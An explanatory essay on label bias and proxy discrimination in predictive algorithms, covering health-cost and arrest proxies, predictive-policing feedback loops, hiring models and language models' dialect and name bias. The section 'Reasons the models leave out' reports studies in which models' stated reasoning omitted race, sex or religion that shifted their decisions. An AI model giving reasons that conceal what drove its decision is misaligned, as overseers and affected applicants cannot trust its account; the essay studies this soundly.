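The researchers trained new models on the same patients, using the same algorithm and no information about race, and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

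The researchers also contacted the developer of the commercial software, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. In a test on the developer's data, a trial version that predicted a mixture of health and cost narrowed the gap in illness between Black patients and less sick white patients with the same score by 84%. The test did not measure how many more Black patients later received care.

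Two of the researchers, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that algorithms trained to predict a mismeasured proxy can reproduce racial bias and scale it up. In the hospital case, A is cost and B is need. The two researchers consider this mechanism distinct from other sources of algorithmic bias, and harder to detect. If a hospital checks the predictions against its bills, the software will appear to work, because the bills measure the cost it was trained to predict.

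### Arrest in place of crime

Court scores such as COMPAS have the same structure, because they use a new arrest as the label for a new crime. There is a lot of evidence that Black Americans face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police mostly discover by actively looking for them. A score trained on those arrests would overstate the risk that Black defendants pose.

Researchers who check these scores have therefore often counted only arrests for violent crime, where police have less choice about whether to act. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this supposedly safer label. They used police reports from 16 US states between 2007 and 2016, keeping only incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. This left about 3.5 million incidents, mostly simple assaults. For each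 type of crime, they calculated how often the police arrested the offender.

| Crime | Arrest rate, white offender | Arrest rate, Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

For assault and robbery, the label was skewed in the opposite direction from drug arrests, because crimes by white offenders were considerably more likely to lead to an arrest.

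Most of the gap came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, police made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white offender, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan.

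Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Differences in how police agencies record crimes could also contribute, and these causes cannot be separated with the available data. The data also leave out unreported crimes, and a national survey suggests that victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019.

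A score trained on arrests throughout Tennessee would probably underestimate how often people in Memphis reoffend, which could help a Memphis defendant at a bail hearing. But most assault victims were the same race as the offender, so the low arrest rate also meant that nobody was arrested for many assaults on Black victims. Calling the label biased "against" or "for" Black people would therefore be too simple.

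These findings complicate the dispute over COMPAS because both the journalists and the software's maker used new arrests to measure whether defendants had reoffended. Their results therefore show how the scores relate to arrests, but not how they relate to crime.

### Why extra inputs can do harm

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding an input to a model can make its predictions worse when the label is a proxy. Developers often include every input they have, assuming that useful ones will improve the prediction and useless ones will do no harm.

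In the cost example, suppose the model receives only the number of conditions. It has no data that distinguishes the groups, so it predicts the overall average of $850 per condition for everyone. The programme then admits people with six or more conditions, 500 from each group, just as it would if it ranked people by illness. If the developers add a postcode that reveals the group, the model predicts cost perfectly, but its predictions now skew admissions.

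An extra input can also cause harm by changing what the other inputs imply. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of a score that predicts arrest from a person's past arrests, with or without their neighbourhood as a second input.

Suppose that half the people in each of two neighbourhoods have an 80% chance of committing a crime in a given year, and the other half have a 20% chance. Police arrest half of those who commit a crime in the first neighbourhood, but only a tenth in the second. Suppose also that two people, one from each neighbourhood, had no arrests last year. The first person's clean record is better evidence of good behaviour, because offenders in that neighbourhood are much more likely to be arrested. The first person is therefore less likely than the second to commit a crime this year (44% against 49%), but more likely to be arrested (22% against 5%).

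A model that predicts arrest and uses neighbourhood as an input will rate the first person more than four times as risky as the second, though the first is slightly less likely to commit a crime. Without that input, it has to give them the same score, which is much closer to the truth.

The paper proves a general condition. Let *Z* be the extra input and *X* all the others. If the model's prediction changes in a straight line with *Z*, developers should leave *Z* out whenever

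Cov(Y*, Z | X) and Cov(Y, Z | X) have opposite signs

The covariance, Cov, is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The bar means the comparison is between people with the same *X*. In the example, among people with clean records, heavier policing goes with more arrests and less crime.

The proof compares the two models' predictions for people with the same *X*. The larger model's predictions for them vary with *Z*, but average to the single prediction that the smaller model gives them all. Adding *Z* therefore only spreads the predictions out. If they spread in the direction of the truth, the model can improve, but if they spread the other way, its average squared error must grow.

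Random error does not cause this problem. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that adding an input can't increase the expected error if the label equals the truth plus noise unrelated to the inputs. This fits the case of the kidney formula, where adding cystatin C helped. The researchers had measured kidney function directly and could check their estimates against those measurements.

Developers can calculate the covariance with the proxy from their data, but they usually can't calculate the covariance with the construct, because they have no record of the construct. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county and trained two models to predict new arrests. One used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since nobody knows which of these people committed new crimes, the researchers simulated new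 offenses under different assumptions. The smaller model did better if they assumed that, among people of the same age with the same number of past arrests, those from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend. The larger model did better if they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. Arrest data alone can't show which assumption is right.

The answer is clearer in health data because they include a measure of illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using an artificial dataset that Obermeyer's team had released to mimic its patient records. One model used 150 inputs, including demographic details and past spending. The other used only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of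 these patients at every programme size they tried, and it also selected more Black patients. The same mistake had reduced both accuracy and fairness, so the two did not conflict here.

### Five sources of error in a label

So far the recorded outcome has simply been a poor measure of the construct. A label can also go wrong because an earlier decision affected the outcome, or affected whether anyone recorded it. Guerdan and colleagues use "target variable bias" for all of these problems and identify five sources:

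- *Outcome measurement error*: the recorded outcome differs systematically from the construct, as when managers' reviews stand in for job performance.
- *Intervention effects*: an earlier decision changed the outcome, as when a treatment works and the patient therefore looks like someone who was never at risk.
- *Selective labels*: the outcome exists only for people whom an earlier decision let through or singled out, such as defendants released on bail.
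- *Selection bias*: earlier decisions depended on people's characteristics, so some groups appear too often or too rarely among the recorded outcomes.
- *Confounding*: something missing from the data, such as what a caller told a social worker, influenced both the earlier decision and the outcome.

Of the five problems, only outcome measurement error can arise when the decision has no effect on what the model predicts, as when software estimates the calories in a meal. Most of the systems that courts, hospitals and welfare offices use can have all five. Rotterdam's fraud model had at least three. Its label counted honest mistakes as fraud, the model had outcomes only for people the city had investigated, and the city had not chosen those people at random.

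Measurement error and the effects of earlier decisions can also make each other worse. If a hospital has spent little on a group, the software predicts low costs for that group and keeps its members out of the programme. The hospital then continues to spend little on them, and those bills become training data for the next model.

### Feedback

Researchers have studied this kind of loop most closely in predictive policing, where police use software to decide which parts of a city to patrol. Officers record the crimes they find there, and the records go back into the software.

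*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an independent estimate of drug use, which came from a simulated population matched to the city's real one. According to the American Mathematical Society, the simulated residents had an age, gender, race, income and home based on census data, and the researchers randomly assigned drug use to them with probabilities from a national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard as elsewhere. Most residents of those two areas had low incomes and were not white.

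Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm that PredPol, one of the largest vendors of such software, had published. In this algorithm, each crime raises the predicted crime rate nearby by an amount that fades over time. It used only the type, place and time of past crimes. Even so, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

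For that first test, Lum and Isaac assumed that sending more police to an area did not change the number of crimes recorded there. In a second simulation, they raised the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the new records back into it. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted and untargeted areas kept widening. The 20% was an assumption, so this simulation shows that a feedback loop can occur, but not how strong it would be in Oakland.

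PredPol objected that it did not predict drug crimes. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company said that police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods, which concedes that drug records are a poor guide to drug crime. Other critics pointed out that people don't always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live may not show where drug crimes happen. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that most drug use takes place indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. She added that the feedback result would hold even if the map were wrong.

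The company's founders later ran their own study in Los Angeles. They found that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether PredPol or human analysts chose the places to patrol (The Markup, 2021). This is some evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but it doesn't show that either chose fairly, since both can rely on the same records.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved the idea mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Their model has one police officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains a ball for each crime on record, red for A and black for B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour to the urn.

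Let *n* be the number of balls for an area and *λ* its true crime rate. When a new ball goes in, the probability that it belongs to A is

n(A)λ(A) / [n(A)λ(A) + n(B)λ(B)]

The urn would reflect the true crime rates only if it gained balls for A in the proportion λ(A) / [λ(A) + λ(B)], without the *n* terms. The *n* terms appear because the old records determine where the officer goes, and the officer finds crimes only there.

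If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols settles at a random value, and the starting records determine which values are likely. The officer never learns that the areas are equal. If B's crime rate is only slightly higher, such as 11% against A's 10%, the urn eventually fills almost entirely with balls for B, and the officer ends up going only there, whatever the starting records were.

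Real police records also include calls from the public, which come in regardless of where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues show that these reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. The remaining error can be small. If residents' reports and officers' discoveries count equally and both match the true rates, their formula would send the officer to B on 53.6% of days in this example, instead of the correct 52.4%. But when they ran the PredPol algorithm on the Oakland data, its patrol rates varied wildly between runs, and it still seemed prone to runaway feedback when the data included many reports.

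The proof also points to a remedy, discarding some of the records from the areas police visit most. Suppose two areas have the same crime rate, but an officer spends 90% of days in A and 10% in B. The officer will find about nine crimes in A for each one in B. If the software ignores 90% of the discoveries from A and 10% of those from B, the two areas contribute equally. In simulations, this brought both the urn and PredPol close to the correct rates.

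The remedy applies only to crimes that officers discover themselves. It also relies on the generous assumption that officers discover crime, and residents report it, at a rate that matches the true crime rate. If people in one area have stopped calling the police, discarding records from the other area will not recover the missing calls.

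## How do race, sex or age get in when nobody has coded them?

In the Oakland simulation, PredPol's algorithm targeted Black residents more than white residents, although it had no data on race. Deleting the columns for race, sex and age from a program's data is seldom enough to stop it from discriminating by them, although organisations often assume it is. The remaining columns usually contain much of the same information, which researchers call *redundant encoding*. Several inputs together can reveal a person's sex almost completely, even though each may reveal little by itself.

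### Deleting the column

Suppose a firm has always hired 60% of the qualified men who applied and 30% of the equally qualified women. It deletes the applicants' sex from its data, then trains a model on those hiring decisions. The data still include whether each person studied a language at university, played netball at school and spent a year or more out of work. Among 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, each of these facts is true of 80% of the women and 20% of the men. Within each sex, the three facts are unrelated to each other and to how well people do the job.

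| Facts that are true | Men | Women | Chance that the person is a woman | Hiring rate the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 8 | 1.5% | 59.5% |
| One | 384 | 96 | 20% | 54% |
| Two | 96 | 384 | 80% | 36% |
| Three | 8 | 512 | 98.5% | 30.5% |

If the firm interviews everyone with a predicted rate above 50%, it will interview 896 men and 104 women. With the sex column in the data, it would have interviewed all 1,000 men and no women. Deleting the column changed the outcome for only about one applicant in ten. With five such facts instead of three, the firm would interview 942 men and 58 women.

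No part of this model represents sex. Training only linked certain facts in people's records to a lower rate of hiring. The model also turns away 104 men, because their records resemble those of the women the firm used to reject. If the three facts were equally common among men and women, the model would predict 45% for everyone.

### St George's

Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program in the 1970s to do the first screening of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save work and make selection more consistent. This screening mattered because the school rejected about three-quarters of applicants without an interview and made offers to about 70% of those it interviewed.

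Franglen based the program on how he and his colleagues chose applicants. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that by 1979 the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

The application form did not ask about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth and classed applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". An applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name alone, and women lost three points on average. According to the editorial, reprinted in the AI Incident Database, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been refused an interview because of their sex or racial origin.

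The inference was still written into this program, so people who opened it could find it. Some staff found it in an internal review, but Franglen told them the rules came from past admissions and would have only a marginal effect. In December 1986 two senior lecturers took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of discrimination.

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program only reflected the selectors' own bias and added none. They also note that St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. These percentages mean little without the share of such names among applicants, which nobody could calculate. The Commission therefore recommended adding a question about racial origin to the form.

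### Amazon

Amazon's recruiting models had no such rule. Dastin (2018) describes them in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources. According to the report, a team began work in 2014 and built 500 models for different jobs and locations. It trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models rated candidates from one to five stars.

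The résumés covered ten years, and most came from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the models did not rate men and women alike for technical jobs. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to be neutral to these terms, but the models could still discriminate in other ways. They gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". An engineer reviewing a list of 50,000 terms would probably not have recognised either word as a sign of sex.

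Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models also recommended unqualified people and gave results that seemed almost random. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. Dastin's report gives no figure for how much being a woman lowered a score.

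### How much the strength of the proxies matters

Amazon's models could disadvantage women only because the past data favoured men and some words distinguished men from women. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how these two conditions interact.

They measured the strength of the proxies by training a second model to guess the protected characteristic from all the other inputs. They called that model's AU-ROC the sAUC. A value of 0.5 means the inputs reveal nothing about the characteristic, and 1 means they reveal it completely. In the hiring example, any one of the three facts would give an sAUC of 0.8, and all three together would give 0.94.

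The researchers then deliberately added label bias to the training data. They changed some or all of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels, such as "good credit risk", to unfavourable ones, and left the test data unchanged. For each group, they calculated the share of people with a favourable label in the test data whom the model correctly identified. The gap in the table is the advantaged group's share minus the disadvantaged group's.

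| Data | Characteristic | sAUC | Gap with original labels | Gap with all favourable labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| US census, income | Marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Crime in US communities | Race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| US census, income | Sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Images of skin conditions | Skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| German loans | Age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
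| COMPAS defendants | Race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| US census, employment | Race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The gaps ended up largest in the four cases with the strongest proxies and barely changed in the two with the weakest. Where proxies were strong, a little label bias was enough to produce a large gap. In the income data, for example, changing a fifth of the favourable labels raised the gap between men and women from 0.08 to 0.21.

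These data sets differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't show that proxies caused the difference. Ceccon and colleagues therefore also worked within single data sets, removing one at a time the inputs most closely correlated with the protected characteristic. As they removed these proxies, the same label bias produced a smaller gap.

Wrong labels still do harm when proxies are weak. In the employment data, changing the labels made the model miss more people with favourable labels in both groups, because it could not distinguish the people whose labels were wrong. The extra errors were spread more evenly between the groups, so the gap between them stayed small.

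Ceccon and colleagues also tested the common advice to collect more data about disadvantaged groups. Leaving the group out of training made little difference to the gap in most cases. When a fifth of the group's favourable labels were wrong, the gap was slightly smaller without the group in six of the eight cases, though most of these differences were within the variation between runs. More records of a group don't help much if their labels are biased.

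A high sAUC shows that a model could infer the protected characteristic, but not that it does or that anyone is worse off as a result. A model can infer sex almost perfectly from the X-rays, yet the gap was only 0.01 until the researchers altered the labels.

### The same decisions with opposite verdicts

Many auditors call a decision biased if changing only the person's protected characteristic would change the decision. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, prove that, under this definition, a decision can count as biased in one program and unbiased in another, even when both programs make the same decision about every real person.

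Their example uses a simplified set of German credit records, in which no woman is both single and borrowing to buy a car. Imagine two rules for approving a loan:

Rule 1: approve anyone who is single, is borrowing for a car and is a man.

Rule 2: approve anyone who is single and is borrowing for a car.

In this population the two rules approve exactly the same people, all of them men. If an auditor changes the recorded sex of one of these men, Rule 1 rejects him and Rule 2 still approves him, so only Rule 1 counts as biased. But the population contains no one like the altered applicant, a single woman borrowing for a car. The proof shows that one can build such a pair of programs whenever known facts about real people allow some input to reveal the protected characteristic in at least some circumstances.

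The definition therefore depends on how the program is written, so a program can count as unbiased while treating people exactly as a biased one does. A bank that rewrote Rule 1 as Rule 2 would pass the audit without changing any of its decisions.

Sonna and Grastien propose looking instead at which real people an explanation covers. They define an explanation as a set of facts about a person that together guarantee the decision, none of which can be dropped. If an explanation leaves out sex but covers only men, they call it a factor of proxy discrimination. They count a decision as biased if every explanation for it either includes the protected characteristic or is of this kind. In their example, an applicant called Yahya receives a good rating for reasons that include being single and borrowing for a car. The explanation doesn't include sex, but it could apply only to a man.

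This definition covers Rule 2, but it requires certainty, so one woman with a car loan would be enough to exempt the rule. The definition would also exempt the model in the hiring example, which selects 896 men and 104 women for interviews, because every combination of the three facts occurs in both sexes.

In other cases it flags decisions that few people would object to. For example, a hospital that offers a scan to everyone who is pregnant is using an explanation that covers only women. Sonna and Grastien partly answer this by adding a fairness test, which checks whether people with the same aptitude for the outcome receive the same treatment, even if that aptitude shows up differently in their records. Somebody then has to decide which records in one group correspond to which in the other, which is a judgement about the construct.

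### When a predictive input is legitimate

Pregnancy is a legitimate reason for a scan because it matters to the decision itself. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz use this idea to define proxy discrimination in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). They count a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if the practice is useful at least partly because of its link to that group. No one has to intend this. If a protected characteristic helps to predict the outcome, and the data lack a more direct measure of whatever makes it predictive, a model will tend to use substitutes for it. Removing the obvious substitutes leads it to use less obvious ones.

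One way to apply this is to check whether an input still predicts the outcome among people of the same group. In the hiring example, women who played netball were hired as often as women who didn't, so netball predicts rejection only because it indicates sex. If time out of work predicted slower work among men and among women separately, it would carry some information of its own. Many inputs both indicate the group and carry information of their own, and the dispute is then about how much group information to tolerate for the sake of the rest.

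The check has two weaknesses. It requires a record of the characteristic that the organisation has deleted, as the Commission found at St George's. It also relies on the label being accurate. If managers mark down men and women alike for career breaks, a break will predict poor reviews within each sex even if it has no effect on anyone's work.

In their 2022 tutorial *What Is a Proxy and Why Is It a Problem?*, Margarita Boyarskaya, Solon Barocas and Hanna Wallach argued that people in policy debates often warn about proxy variables without making clear what makes something a proxy or why it is objectionable. Correlation can't be the whole answer. In a large data set, almost every input correlates at least slightly with race, sex or age, so banning every input that does would leave almost nothing to predict with.

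In their editorial on St George's, Lowry and Macpherson accept that some overseas doctors lacked the English to practise safely, so a foreign name might have predicted a real problem. They still call a foreign name an inefficient way to exclude people with poor English, and recommend better language tests. Concern about poor English could not have justified the school's program in any case, because everyone who applied on that form would have had a good command of the language. By the same reasoning, an organisation that can measure a relevant quality directly at a reasonable cost has little excuse for guessing it from a name or another proxy.

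Bias can arise without an explicit belief about a group, or a variable for one, through ordinary-looking inferences from attributes correlated with the group. In *Algorithmic Bias* (2021), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that this creates a dilemma, which she calls the Proxy Problem. Removing the sensitive attribute leaves those inferences in place, but removing the correlated attributes as well risks making judgements less accurate, because those attributes also carry information relevant to the decision. Johnson finds the same structure in human thinking, where a manager who sincerely never thinks about race can still rely on accents and neighbourhoods. She concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution, since someone has to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up, and for whom.

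Her dilemma is real when the label is sound, but if the label is biased, some of the accuracy lost by removing inputs is just accuracy at reproducing that bias. In Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' health data, the model with fewer inputs found more of the patients who became ill. Without the three facts, the hiring model would predict the firm's past decisions less well but would be no worse at finding people who can do the job.

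### Language models and dialect

An organisation that gives a language model a résumé or a letter has no columns for race, sex or age to delete. The writer's name, college and way of writing can each reveal these traits.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found that language models show racial prejudice in how they respond to dialect. The research mainly compares Standard American English with African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety with consistent rules of its own, such as leaving out "is" in some sentences. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models described a person fairly positively when a text stated that the person was African American, but negatively when only the dialect implied it. The difference was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the newer models in the study,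 which their developers had trained with human feedback.

Later models still do this. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Törnberg wrote 35 short texts in both varieties with the same content, and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. All 19 models were less likely to call the AAVE version professional, by an average of 77 percentage points, and less likely to call its writer hireable, by an average of 31 points.

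The first result may partly reflect the question, since many employers would also call AAVE unprofessional in a cover letter. The lower ratings for hireability are harder to excuse, and 16 of the 19 models also rated the writers as less intelligent. Törnberg produced the AAVE texts by applying a list of documented features, so they may be more uniform than real people's writing.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models with adjectives relevant to housing. The models associated both African American Vernacular English and a Nigerian vernacular with more negative adjectives than they did standard American English. But a prestigious variety of Nigerian English, whose speakers share the nationality and race of those who use the vernacular, did better in some contexts. This suggests that the models respond to a dialect's social standing as well as to race.

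Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found more bias when a model was given tweets with the same intent in the two American varieties together rather than one at a time. Further training reduced the average disparity for some traits when the model judged tweets singly, but the improvement did not hold consistently in side-by-side comparisons. Employers often choose between candidates, so tests that score one text at a time may understate the bias.

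### Names, colleges and the opposite direction

Studies that signal race or sex by name mostly find the reverse. In a second experiment, Törnberg put different names into otherwise identical biographies. All 19 models rated people with Black-associated names as more hireable than people with white-associated names, by an average of 3 points, and people with Arab names by nearly 8. Yet 18 of the 19 rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. He suggests that developers have overcorrected the bias auditors most often look for, while leaving other stereotypes in place. This would explain the pattern, but he did not test it.

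Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, show that bias in résumé screening can depend on the context the model is given. They asked models to screen résumés that differed only in signs of race or sex, and told them not to discriminate. In a simple test, the four open models treated Black and white candidates almost alike. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. One model's gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates. Across the models and settings, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description did not eliminate the gap.

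The researchers also removed the names and added one line about membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. There is good evidence that the models inferred race from the college, rather than reacting to something else it signals. The researchers had used a different set of texts to locate patterns inside the open models that correspond to race, and neutralising those patterns greatly reduced the gap.

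Rozado (2026) found smaller effects in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank. He asked 20 models to choose between two people, then swapped their genders and asked again. For promotions, loans and other desirable outcomes, most models chose women slightly more often. Deleting the gender field reduced this preference but didn't remove it, probably because the names remained. For layoffs, evictions and other unwelcome outcomes, the choices were close to even. The effect of ethnicity was extremely small, and it disappeared when he deleted the ethnicity field. The order of the candidates had a marked effect, and most models tended to prefer whoever came first when the outcome was desirable.

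These effects don't cancel out. A Black applicant might gain a little from a name and lose much more from a way of writing, while a white man with an identical résumé might lose an interview because of his name. Both would be treated unequally for reasons unrelated to the job. The size and direction of the effect depend on the cue, the prompt and whether the model compares candidates, so a single figure for "the bias of language models" would be misleading. Most of this evidence comes from invented tasks and from models released in 2025 or earlier.

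### Reasons the models leave out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a reviewer who reads it may not be able to tell whether race or sex played a part. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the signs of race or sex changed. Its reasoning did not mention either characteristic for any of these résumés.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searched systematically for such omissions in seven models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. A separate language model proposed traits that might matter and wrote two versions of each application, one with the trait and one without. The researchers counted a trait as a hidden bias if it significantly shifted the decisions and the model gave it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

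Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one applicant because of the debt-to-income ratio and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Overall, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

Every hidden effect of gender in the study favoured women, and every hidden effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Most were between 2 and 6 points. But two of the models also favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, by 3 to 4 points, and three favoured applicants who appeared proficient in English. These preferences could work against some of the same minorities, depending on how they write.

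Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, and leave it to others to judge whether a shift is unfair. Rewriting the applications may have changed more than the intended trait, although a filter removed 42% of the proposed traits for this reason. The hiring test covered only software engineers, so it can't show whether the models would also favour women who applied to be nurses or chief executives.

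Mentioning a trait does not prove that it affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast's responses mentioned applicants' likely ethnicity far more often than the other models' responses did, but in loan decisions they typically included a statement that ethnicity was irrelevant.

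## Why do tests before release miss the skew, and which tests find it?

Developers who can't rely on a model's stated reasons can test its output instead. They usually hold back some of their records and compare the model's predictions with the outcomes recorded there. But if those outcomes are a proxy, such as cost or arrests, the test only shows how well the model predicts the proxy, so a model can pass easily without measuring what the developers intended.

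### Testing against the proxy

Suppose a welfare office wants to find fraud and trains a model on whether past claims were inaccurate. Groups A and B each have 1,000 claimants, 20 of whom commit fraud. The rules for group B are more complicated, so 180 of its members make an honest mistake, compared with 80 in group A. The model flags every inaccurate claim and no others.

| | Group A | Group B |
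|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged people whose claim is inaccurate | 100% | 100% |
| People with accurate claims who get flagged | 0% | 0% |
| Flagged people who committed fraud | 20% | 10% |
| Honest people who get flagged | 8% | 18% |

The model gets perfect results on the second and third rows, which are common measures of accuracy and fairness. It is also calibrated, meaning that people with the same score have the same average outcome, because the records use inaccuracy as the outcome. The last two rows show the skew, but the office can't calculate them without knowing who meant to deceive it.

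The first row doesn't depend on the label, so the office could see that the model flags twice as many people in group B. But it could not tell from this whether the difference was justified, since group B might really have committed more fraud.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions looked for benefit fraud with an algorithm whose proxy target was whether a claim included an inaccuracy. As in Rotterdam, this label counted honest errors as fraud. According to the paper, independent investigations later found that the algorithm's errors differed systematically by characteristics such as age and disability. The Guardian reported on the case in 2024.

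Comparing error rates between groups can therefore reveal part of a problem even when the label is poor. But the department could have equalised those rates and still sent investigators to people who had misread a form, because the label would still have included honest errors.

### The UK liver score

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation in the UK, ranks most patients waiting for a liver by a Transplant Benefit Score. When a liver becomes available, a program calculates each suitable patient's score from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that doctors cannot override the score, which leaves them less discretion than most decision-support systems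 do.

The scheme began in 2018 and aims to give each liver to the person whose life it would extend the most. But NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as a patient's estimated five-year survival with the transplant minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list, so it leaves out any benefit after five years.

Suppose a 62-year-old woman would live 1 more year without a transplant and 12 with one, and a 30-year-old man would live 3 more years without a transplant and 35 with one. The transplant would give her 11 extra years and him 32. If only the first 5 years count, her gain is 5 − 1 = 4 years and his is 5 − 3 = 2 years, so she ranks ahead of him.

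The real score has the same problem. Narayanan and colleagues explain that younger patients are more likely than older ones to survive five years without a transplant, but about equally likely to do so with one. Expected survival with a transplant is about 4.5 years for most groups, so it barely affects the ranking. In practice, the score mostly measures how soon someone would die without a new liver.

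Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that the gap between younger patients and the over-60s later grew to 156 days. The gap roughly quadrupled, but the wait did not, despite the headline. The scheme also replaced regional lists with a national one, so the score may not explain the whole change.

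The developers tested the score before release. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe a simulation on patients whose records they had not used to build the models. Testing on new patients is a good way to check whether a model has merely memorised its data, but it can't show how much later years matter if the test also stops counting at five years.

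The developers chose five years because their follow-up data went no further. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned through official channels that the limit would understate the benefit to younger patients. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have realised how severe the effect would be. They also note that public information about the scheme listed its inputs prominently, which may reflect a belief that bias comes from the inputs, though in this case it came mainly from the choice of what to predict.

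Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis, helped to make the skew widely known. She asked the health service to explain the score, and staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She then found an online calculator that the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison had built with his team, and saw how the score treated people of her age. In November 2023 the Financial Times published an investigation centred on her case, in which the liver specialist Palak Trivedi said that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

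Anyone with a working calculator can change one input at a time, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's model. This test doesn't require outcome data or the model's code.

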